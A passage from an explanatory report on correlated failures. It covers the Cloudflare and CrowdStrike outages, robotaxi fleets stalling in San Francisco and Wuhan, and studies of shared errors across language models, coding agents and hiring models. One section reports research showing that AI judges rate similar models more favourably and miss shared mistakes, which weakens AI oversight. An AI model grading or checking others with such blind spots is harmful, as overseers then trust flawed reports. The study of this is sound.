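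The query built the list of features from the column names of a database table. The database stored this table in pieces on different machines and also provided a combined view of them. The query didn't specify which of the two to use, but this hadn't mattered because it had access only to the columns of the combined view. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers began to change the database permissions so that users could also see the columns of the underlying pieces. The change was meant to improve security and reliability by controlling each user's access more precisely. But it also made the query return the same columns more than once, which put duplicate features in the new file.

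Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles each request, reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features. Only about 60 were in use, but the new file exceeded the limit. (Prince writes that the file doubled in size and, elsewhere, that the number of rows more than doubled. Doubling 60 gives only 120, and he doesn't explain how the number passed 200.) The latest version of the proxy detected that there were too many features but had no way to handle the error, so it crashed.

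Cloudflare therefore had a check that CrowdStrike lacked. Falcon didn't compare the number of items a rule required with the number available. Cloudflare's proxy counted the features correctly but then crashed because of the result. The check protected the machine's memory, but it would have protected the websites only if the proxy had rejected the new file and kept using the previous one.

### An outage that looked like an attack

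Prince dates the start of the failures to 11:20, though his timeline puts the first errors that customers saw at 11:28. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage analysis* (2025), based on monitoring from outside Cloudflare, puts the start at about 11:30. The network then repeatedly recovered and failed again.

This happened because the engineers were changing the permissions one part of the database at a time. When the query ran on a part they had already changed, it produced a bad file and the network failed, until the query ran on an unchanged part and produced a good file. Once half the database had changed, each new file would have had about an even chance of being bad, so the network would have switched between working and failing about every ten minutes on average. Eventually every part of the database produced bad files, and the network stayed down.

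An internal fault doesn't usually come and go like this, so the engineers suspected an attack in which many computers flood a network with traffic. A series of very large attacks of this kind had happened recently. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at the same time. This was a coincidence, but it led some of the team to think that someone was attacking both the page and the network.

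Changing a system gradually normally makes a fault easier to find, because engineers can compare the part they have changed with the rest. Cloudflare lost this advantage because it sent every file to the whole network, even though it was changing the database gradually. At any moment, all the proxies had the same file, whether it was good or bad.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers began to investigate a minute later. They started with a storage service that seemed to be running badly, but the proxy's failure was causing its problems. By 13:37 they were confident that the Bot Management file had caused the outage. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had sent an earlier, working version of the file to the whole network and most traffic was flowing again. The last services recovered at 17:06.

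The bad file was a common cause of the proxies' failures, and it also set off cascades inside Cloudflare. The storage service depended on the proxy, and the website where customers change their settings depended on the storage service. When the engineers restored the good file, so many customers tried to log in that the settings website slowed down again until about 15:30. Cloudflare's debugging tools also made things worse by using a lot of computing power to add details to each error report.

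Customers who wanted to bypass Cloudflare during the outage often couldn't reach the settings they needed to change. Those who did bypass it lost its protection against attacks. Aaron Turner of the consultancy IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several prominent websites had gone without that protection for about eight hours. He advised any company that had bypassed Cloudflare to check whether an intruder had got in and was still there.

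### The same file failed in two ways

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2, and both received the oversized file. FL2 crashed and returned error pages. FL kept running without errors, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites on FL that used the scores to block bots therefore blocked large numbers of real visitors, while the rest were unaffected.

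FL's failure did less damage overall. At 13:05, before finding the cause, Cloudflare's engineers switched two internal services to FL, an older version of the proxy. The disruption shrank, even though FL had the same problem.

But FL's false scores were much harder to notice than FL2's error pages. If every customer had still been on FL, the engineers would have had far fewer error pages to alert them, and the fault might well have lasted longer.

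The false scores were the closest either incident came to many AI deployments making the same wrong decision. But the zeros came from a failure in the software around the model, not from the model misjudging visitors, and the websites' rules treated them as real scores.

### Fast to send, slow to undo

Both companies had reason to send updates quickly, since customers without the latest rules are exposed to the latest attacks. But Cloudflare's fault came from a database change rather than new information about an attack, and it spread as fast as an urgent warning because it affected the same file. Cloudflare ended the outage by going back to an earlier version of the file, so running on slightly old data was clearly better than being down. The pressure for speed continued, and on 5 December Cloudflare had another outage, lasting about 25 minutes, after changing its configuration to protect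 against a newly discovered weakness in widely used web software.

Both companies also trusted data more than code. Meyers said that CrowdStrike had released its sensor code in stages but not its detection rules, because it regarded them as configuration. Cloudflare checked the files its customers submitted more carefully than the ones it generated itself. The industry had had a warning in 2007. Swalwell told the hearing that a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, had crashed Windows computers that year, and that Symantec had then begun to release its updates gradually.

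Both failures were obvious to users almost at once, apart from the false scores. Cloudflare's engineers took longer to find the cause because their failure was intermittent, but they then recovered much faster.

| | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Failures begin | 04:09 UTC, 19 July 2024 | 11:20 UTC, 18 November 2025 |
| Company stops sending the faulty file | 05:27, after 78 minutes | 14:24, after about three hours |
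| Recovery | Over 97% of sensors online after nearly six days | Most traffic flowing at 14:30, six minutes later |

(For CrowdStrike, 04:09 is when the file went out. Each machine crashed some time after receiving it.)

Cloudflare could recover quickly because the proxies ran on its own machines and could still receive a new file after crashing. CrowdStrike's file disabled computers belonging to thousands of other organisations, and many of those computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction.

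## Why have whole robotaxi fleets stopped at once?

Waymo robotaxis stopped in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 because of a power cut, not a faulty file. The power cut switched off traffic lights across the city, and many of the cars sent requests for a remote team to confirm that they could cross. The team couldn't answer fast enough. In Wuhan, about a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road on the evening of 31 March 2026. The cause is still not public.

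### What the car decides and what it asks

A Waymo car steers, brakes and chooses its path without human help. When its software is unsure how to proceed, it sends a question to a team called Remote Assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these workers don't watch the cars continuously and that the software can reject their advice.

Remote assistance workers can do little for a car that stays stuck. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, some American staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to get it out of a traffic lane, but Waymo said it had never used this outside training. Otherwise, someone has to go to the car.

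Other companies have similar arrangements. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, covers the answers of seven American companies that develop self-driving vehicles. All seven use remote staff, and all refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Several said that a vehicle that can't get a timely answer from remote staff will put itself in a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling off to the side of the road.

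### The blackout in San Francisco

The power cut began with a fire at a substation and affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion.

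According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the first signals went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for about five hours. Waymo began calling cars back at about 3 p.m., but this was because its own facilities had also lost power. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service. Waymo didn't explain in the filing what changed at 5 p.m.

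Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the area affected by the blackout. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, an average of about two per car. Several accounts report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. At a city hearing in March, its representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

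Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the cellular link between the cars and the remote staff. Waymo says instead that the requests got through, but there were too many of them. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, had already suggested something similar. In The Independent's *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*, he called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started.

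### Why the remote team fell behind

Suppose a company runs a thousand robotaxis, and each asks one question every 100 minutes on average. Ten questions arrive each minute, and the company has enough staff to answer 20. (These figures are invented, since Waymo doesn't publish its own.)

If the cars send questions independently of each other, this capacity is plenty. More than 20 questions arrive in only about one minute out of 630, and the staff catch up almost immediately. A bigger fleet could safely run with a smaller percentage of spare capacity. A hundred thousand cars would send about 1,000 questions a minute, with a standard deviation of only 32, so 10% spare capacity would nearly always be enough.

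Now suppose a blackout makes each car send a question every 10 minutes. A hundred questions arrive each minute and the staff still answer 20, so the backlog at first grows by 80 a minute. Growth then slows, because waiting cars don't send more questions. If *W* cars are waiting, the others send (1,000 − *W*)/10 questions a minute. When *W* reaches 800, this rate falls to the 20 a minute that the staff can answer, and the backlog stops growing.

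| Minutes since the blackout began | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 315 | 16 minutes |
| 10 | 506 | 25 minutes |
| 30 | 760 | 38 minutes |
| Eventually | 800 | 40 minutes |

After ten minutes, half the fleet is standing still, although every car can still drive and the staff are working at full speed. Even if the lights come back on and each car goes back to asking for help once every 100 minutes, clearing a backlog of 800 takes about an hour. The company could have prevented the backlog by employing five times as many people, but on a normal day those people would be idle 90% of the time.

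The company could also take cars off the road early. Its staff can support only about 200 cars during the blackout, so parking the other 800 out of traffic at the start would leave just as many cars driving and far fewer blocking junctions. The example supports Koopman's criticism. Most of the backlog forms within half an hour, while Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service after requests surged.

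The real queue may have been harder to manage than this one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if their system treats each car as independent. He adds that a badly managed queue could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Whether that ratio is enough depends mostly on how often the cars request help and how often they all request it at once. At a hearing, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

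Waymo's software changes reduce the number of questions instead. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context, so they ask less often about dark signals. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. If such changes cut each car in the example to one question an hour during a blackout, about 17 questions would arrive each minute, and the original staff could cope. But marking a blackout doesn't help with other events that confuse many cars at once. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported that crowds and road closures after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026 trapped about a dozen Waymo cars for so long that some ran out of battery. On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after cars stopped on flooded streets.

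### What is known about Wuhan

Much less is known about the Wuhan failure. The city's police said they had received reports of numerous Apollo Go cars stuck in the middle of roads, and gave a "system failure" as the likely cause. The usual figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police reported no injuries, though online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

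*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes the account of one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. His trip should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours. His repeated calls to customer service went unanswered, and after half an hour an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". He could have opened the doors, but traffic was passing close by.

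Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than had a driving software failure. The automated message fits this explanation. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days later, states it as fact and adds that the loss of contact triggered an automatic stop, but names no source. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

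If Zhu is right, the two incidents need different remedies. More remote staff would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they can't help a car that has lost its connection.

### How regulators responded

China responded to the Wuhan failure by restricting the whole industry. In April, three government agencies met officials from the cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their safety. The authorities also stopped issuing new permits for cars that drive without human intervention. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities. The freeze also applied to Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars hadn't stopped, though they kept their existing services running.

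The freeze has since ended, at least in some cities. Regulators finished their review in late June and gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In October, the carmaker Xpeng announced a permit to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August after about four months, but only in some outlying districts, and some customers there waited a long time without getting a car.

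A draft Chinese standard, completed in June, addresses the weakness that Zhu suspected. It would be mandatory nationwide and would require a self-driving system to handle the situation with its on-board equipment if communications become unstable or remote assistance fails.

Waymo resumed most of its California service the day after the blackout. Emergency provisions in the state's new rules took effect on 1 July 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and if officials close an area to self-driving vehicles, companies have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave it, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. These provisions should help first responders reach a company, but the company could meet both deadlines and still have too few staff to respond when its cars request help.

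California has acted more severely when cars failed to stop. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from California freeways, citing this and other incidents. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

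### Is stopping safe?

Engineers program a car to stop when it can't determine how to proceed because an unnecessary stop usually causes only a delay, while wrongly driving on through a construction zone can kill a road worker. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily defended the Wuhan cars this way, saying they had probably stopped as a deliberate safety measure. Asking a human first doesn't always prevent mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

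A stopped car does little harm only if the traffic around it can keep moving. If just one car stops, other drivers can go around it, an ambulance can use another lane, and someone from the company can collect it. But many cars stopping together can block every lane, and the company has too few people to move them.

In San Francisco, at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout, according to SFCTA. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said the surge in questions from its cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. The backlog therefore slowed the people trying to clear the stopped cars.

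An event that stops a whole fleet is also likely to create emergencies. Koopman gives the example of an earthquake, which could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads when the most ambulances need to use them. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

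Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, has not reached a minimal risk condition. Zhu thinks the Wuhan cars should have pulled over to the roadside. Pulling over seems the better default for a fleet, because it keeps most of the safety benefit of stopping and leaves the road open. But the car must be able to do it without help, and it may have nowhere to go on an elevated road without a hard shoulder or in a street already full of stopped cars.

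## Do AI systems from different makers fail independently?

The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan all belonged to one company's fleet, and the computers that crashed in July 2024 all ran one company's sensor. A customer worried about such failures can buy a second system from another maker. How much that helps depends on how often the two systems are wrong about the same cases.

Software engineers faced the same question about ordinary programs in the 1970s, when they proposed N-version programming. Separate teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, two out of three will hardly ever be wrong at once. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently, using 27 programmers from two universities. The programmers worked without communicating,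 each writing a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that the programs failed together far more often than independent ones would have.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already given a reason to expect this, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to AI systems that write and check software. Let *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) be the chances that systems A and B fail on input *x*. Then, even if neither system influences the other,

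P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(*a*, *b*)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that give A trouble also tend to give B trouble. Ghanem argues that it should be larger for AI systems trained on the same data, because they will tend to have trouble with the same inputs.

### Measuring shared errors

If two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 640 questions and both are wrong on 40, so they are right or wrong together 68% of the time. For two independent models that are each 95% accurate, this agreement rate is 90.5%. Raw agreement therefore rises with accuracy even when the models share no faults, and buyers want models to agree on correct answers. A proper measure compares the number of questions both models get wrong with the number expected at their accuracy if their errors were independent.

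Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and both are wrong on 120 of them instead of the 40 expected if their errors were independent. When one model is wrong, the other is wrong 60% of the time rather than 20%, and the error correlation is ρ = (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5. That is a little higher than the ρ of roughly 0.4 implied by Kohli's panel of nine models, which was equivalent to about two independent ones.

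It also matters whether the models give the same wrong answer. If their answers differ, anyone who compares them can see that at least one is wrong. On questions with four options, two models that pick at random among the three wrong options will choose the same one a third of the time. In the correlated example, we assume they do so three quarters of the time.

| Of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
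|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Only one right | 320 | 160 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 27 | 30 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 90 |

A hospital that ran both models and sent every disagreement to a doctor would miss only the errors in the last row. It would miss 200 errors with one model and 90 with both. If the models failed independently, it would miss only 13 with both.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both corrections in one number, which is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. They take the rate at which two models give the same answer, which is 0.72 + 0.09 = 0.81 in the correlated example. They subtract the rate for independent models of the same accuracy, 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, and divide by 1 − 0.653, which gives 0.45. Their full version uses the probability that each model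 assigns to each option, so two models that split their probability between the same two options count as similar even if their final answers differ.

### Language models on multiple-choice tests

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random rate.

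Having different makers reduced these matches only slightly. Two models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different companies on HuggingFace, and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

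These percentages don't show how often both models are wrong. Two excellent models could match on 90% of their joint errors and still make very few joint errors. Goel and colleagues' measure includes both right and wrong answers, and it supports the same conclusion. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. On both test sets, models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. In a preliminary analysis, they found that switching to a different kind of architecture might not be enough to make models more diverse.

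Shared errors also make one model worse at checking another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of Alibaba's larger Qwen models rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model from Meta 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Part of the explanation, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a judge marks a mistake as correct when it would have made the same one.

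Most of the models in these two studies are now old. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6. They wanted to know whether a buyer could predict joint failures from ordinary text, without an answer key. They collected about 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much the responses had in common by compressing them. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

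[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

A compression program saves space by finding repeated patterns, so this distance is small when the texts share patterns. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the order of the bytes in each response and measured the distance again. They kept only the part of the original distance that wasn't explained by the scrambled texts.

Finally, they gave the models ten unrelated sets of test questions. Pairs of models whose writing differed more made fewer joint errors on all ten sets, after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). Differences in meaning, the more usual measure of diversity, didn't predict joint errors after controlling for accuracy.

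The relationship is consistent but weak, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance, the average was 0.167 for the fifth of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the fifth with the least similar. So choosing models that write differently might halve the excess shared errors, but even the most different pairs shared more errors on average than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether combining such models makes a system more reliable.

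### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Models can make joint errors without sharing any fault. Suppose each model gets 5% of the easier half of the 1,000 questions wrong and 35% of the harder half, so both are still 80% accurate. Even if they err independently on every question, they will both be wrong on about 62 questions instead of 40. In a more extreme case, each model gets 60% of the hardest third wrong and never errs on the rest, so both are wrong on 120 questions, as many as in the correlated example.

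Goel and colleagues checked for this and found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. The cause of shared failures matters less to a buyer than to someone choosing a remedy. A second model that fails on the same hard cases doesn't help the buyer with them, whatever the reason. But training on different data might remove a shared misconception, while it won't make a blurred X-ray easier to read.

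Mistakes in the answer key are a more serious problem, because they can make two correct answers count as a shared error. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of the 1,000 questions, both models answer all 30 correctly, and their other errors are independent. The key then adds 30 joint errors with matching answers. For models that score 80%, this alone raises the rate of matching answers from 33% to 67%, which is more than Kim and colleagues found on Helm. For models that score 90%, it raises the rate to 90%, because better models make fewer real errors but still lose the same 30 marks. Goel and colleagues' measure would also rise, from 0.13 at a score of 80% to 0.29 at 90%.

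Faulty answer keys could therefore produce part of the apparent trend towards more similar errors in better models, but they are less likely to explain all of it. With ten options and models that score 50%, the same 3% of faulty questions would raise the matching rate from about 11% to 21%, well below the 42% on HuggingFace. Tieman and Markou also allow for wrong answers that are popular with other models, which should remove some of the effect of faulty keys.

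### Programs written by AI

Programs provide a cleaner test, because researchers can run them and compare their output with a trusted program's. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents instead of students. The researchers gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked each model to write the program once in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 handled 200 random cases without an error, the same kind of entry test Knight and Leveson used. The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

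Twenty-seven of the programs never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The 21 programs that failed at all form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie nearly in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three languages. Researchers also traced most of the joint failures in the 1986 experiment to a few kinds of mistake, many of them in geometric calculations.

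Ron and colleagues next formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with AI agents is useful. The evidence is weaker than those averages suggest, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two good programs can outvote it. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, much closer to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million.

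*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 competition problems in five languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and had the rest vote in groups of three or five. A group succeeded on a problem only if its majority passed every test.

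Single programs succeeded 88% of the time, while groups that voted succeeded 90% of the time with three programs and 91% with five. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have raised the success rate if the programs had failed independently. The actual gain was 43% of that amount with three programs and 44% with five.

| Programs in the group | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Five programs |
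|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All in the same language | 37% | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models helped much more than asking one model repeatedly. Rewording the instructions hardly mattered. The programs failed together most often on unusual inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed, which are often the inputs where an engineer most wants a backup.

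The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake. They evaluated a grid by totals such as its size and ignored how its contents were arranged.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, which contradicts the multiple-choice studies. Weak models tended to make the same simple mistakes, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs, while the strongest models avoided them. The researchers had also checked their tests against programs written by people, so faulty answer keys should have affected the results less. But they left out the largest frontier models, so it's unclear whether failures would continue to become less similar as models improve.

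### Decisions about people

A person who applies to several employers or banks needs only one of them to decide correctly. Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues evaluated nine commercial models from 2020 to 2022, three each for text, images and speech, on 1.7 million data points. In every setting the team examined, the competing models were all right or all wrong about the same case more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). When one supplier improved its model, most of the benefit went to people whom the other models already classified correctly.

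The team also compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 skin photographs. On darker skin, the models were right or wrong together more often than expected, and on lighter skin slightly less often. The dermatologists showed no such difference between skin tones.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real screening decisions on about 4.2 million job applications, made by 3.4 million people between 2018 and 2022. The company pymetrics screened the applicants for 156 employers by having them play online games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trained a model to recognise people who played like the employer's current staff. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and recruiters were then unlikely to look at them.

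Among people who applied for four jobs, the models rejected 10% for all four. If each job had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied for ten jobs, the models rejected 4% for all ten, compared with about one in 6,000 under the same rough calculation. Most of these people faced different models, but pymetrics reused their game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them for that long.

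It isn't an error for every employer to reject an unsuitable applicant, and the data don't show which applicants would have done the job well. Bommasani and colleagues compare the pymetrics results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed those applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even recruiters who share nothing would tend to reject the same people. The excess at pymetrics is real, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from sharing a supplier.

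The team also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But to bring the chance of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, an applicant would have to apply for 25 jobs of the kind similar people apply for, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

Averages across a supplier's customers can also hide harm to particular groups. American regulators may investigate a job if one racial group's selection rate is significantly below 80% of the most-selected group's. The combined results for all of pymetrics' jobs passed this test for every group, but 10.6% of the individual jobs failed it for Black applicants. Those jobs received 26% of the applications that Black applicants sent.

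All of these models came from one company. Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market using 20 language models from five companies. The models scored real CVs, and each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When all the employers used one model for the same job description, 75% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With 20 different models, about 20% got none. If 20 employers had chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.3%.

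In a version where each employer could hire only one person, employers hired the best candidates when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did, but they were also more accurate. Employers did worst when they all used the same model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem would suggest. But in that case, the applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

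### What a second supplier adds

A second supplier helps most when the first one stops working. A faulty file from CrowdStrike can't crash a computer that runs only a competitor's product, and two AI services on separate infrastructure should rarely go down together. Studies of error correlation don't measure this benefit because they cover wrong answers from systems that are running normally.

A second supplier gives partial protection against wrong answers, and the amount depends on how the buyer uses it. Sending disagreements to a person can work well even when errors are correlated, if the organisation has time to review them. In the example of 1,000 questions, a doctor would have to review 190 cases to reduce the missed errors from 200 to 90. Majority voting needs no reviewer but requires at least three systems, and adding weaker ones can make the result worse. Suppose one model errs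 on 2% of cases and two others on 10% each. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 1.4% of cases, slightly less than the best model alone. If the two weaker models share half their errors, they wrongly outvote the best one on about 5% of cases.

Something similar happened in both programming studies. Nogueira and colleagues found no combination that beat the best single model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS alone succeeded 98% of the time, while the best mixed pair reached 97%. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex passed the entry test, and none of them ever failed, so a buyer who had used only Codex would have done better than the average voting group. But the buyer couldn't have known that beforehand, and voting protects against choosing a bad model.

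The choice of second supplier also matters. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, groups of five programs drawn from GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69% of the possible gain, while one pair of weaker models made the result worse than a single program. A buyer can estimate how well two systems would work together by running both on past cases with known outcomes and counting the cases both get wrong. To test a system that checks another's work, Ghanem proposes planting errors independently and comparing how often the checker misses those with how often it misses the other system's own errors. If it misses the other system's errors more often, the two share blind spots.

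A buyer's own past cases are a better guide than published tests. Most of the studies used multiple-choice questions or short programs, and the hiring study, which used real decisions, covered only one supplier. In use, two banks' models would also draw on each bank's own records, which could make their errors less alike. But if both banks subscribe to the same fraud feed, their errors could become more alike, because a wrong entry would cause errors in both models no matter how differently their makers had trained them.

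## What happens when many AI agents act on the same information?

When AI agents trade shares, their trades move a price that other traders can see. If many agents sell a share after one false report, the price falls, and the fall can seem to confirm the report.

Simulated markets are useful for studying this because the researcher sets an asset's true value and can measure how far the price strays from it. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) ran such a market with AI traders. Agents with accurate information kept the price close to the true value. When every agent received the same false commentary, they did worse than traders who bought and sold at random.

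### Splitting each trade in two

Ross and colleagues split each agent's order *a* into a part that corrects the price and a remainder *r*:

*a* = λ*G* + *r*

*G* is the gap between the true value and the current price. The coefficient λ is how many more shares the agent typically orders for each extra dollar of gap. The researchers estimate λ by fitting a straight line to the agent's orders, and *r* is the difference between an order and the fitted line.

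Suppose a share is worth $120 but trades at $100. An agent usually buys 1.5 shares per dollar of gap, so the corrective part of its order is 30 shares. If it buys only 22 because the price has been falling lately, the remainder is −8. If another agent buys 38, its remainder of +8 cancels the first. But if every agent buys 22, the orders fall short by 8 shares per agent, however many agents there are.

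A remainder may reflect a sensible response to a trend or a shortage of cash rather than a mistake. Either way, if the agents' remainders are correlated, part of their variance survives averaging, just as it does with forecasts that share an error.

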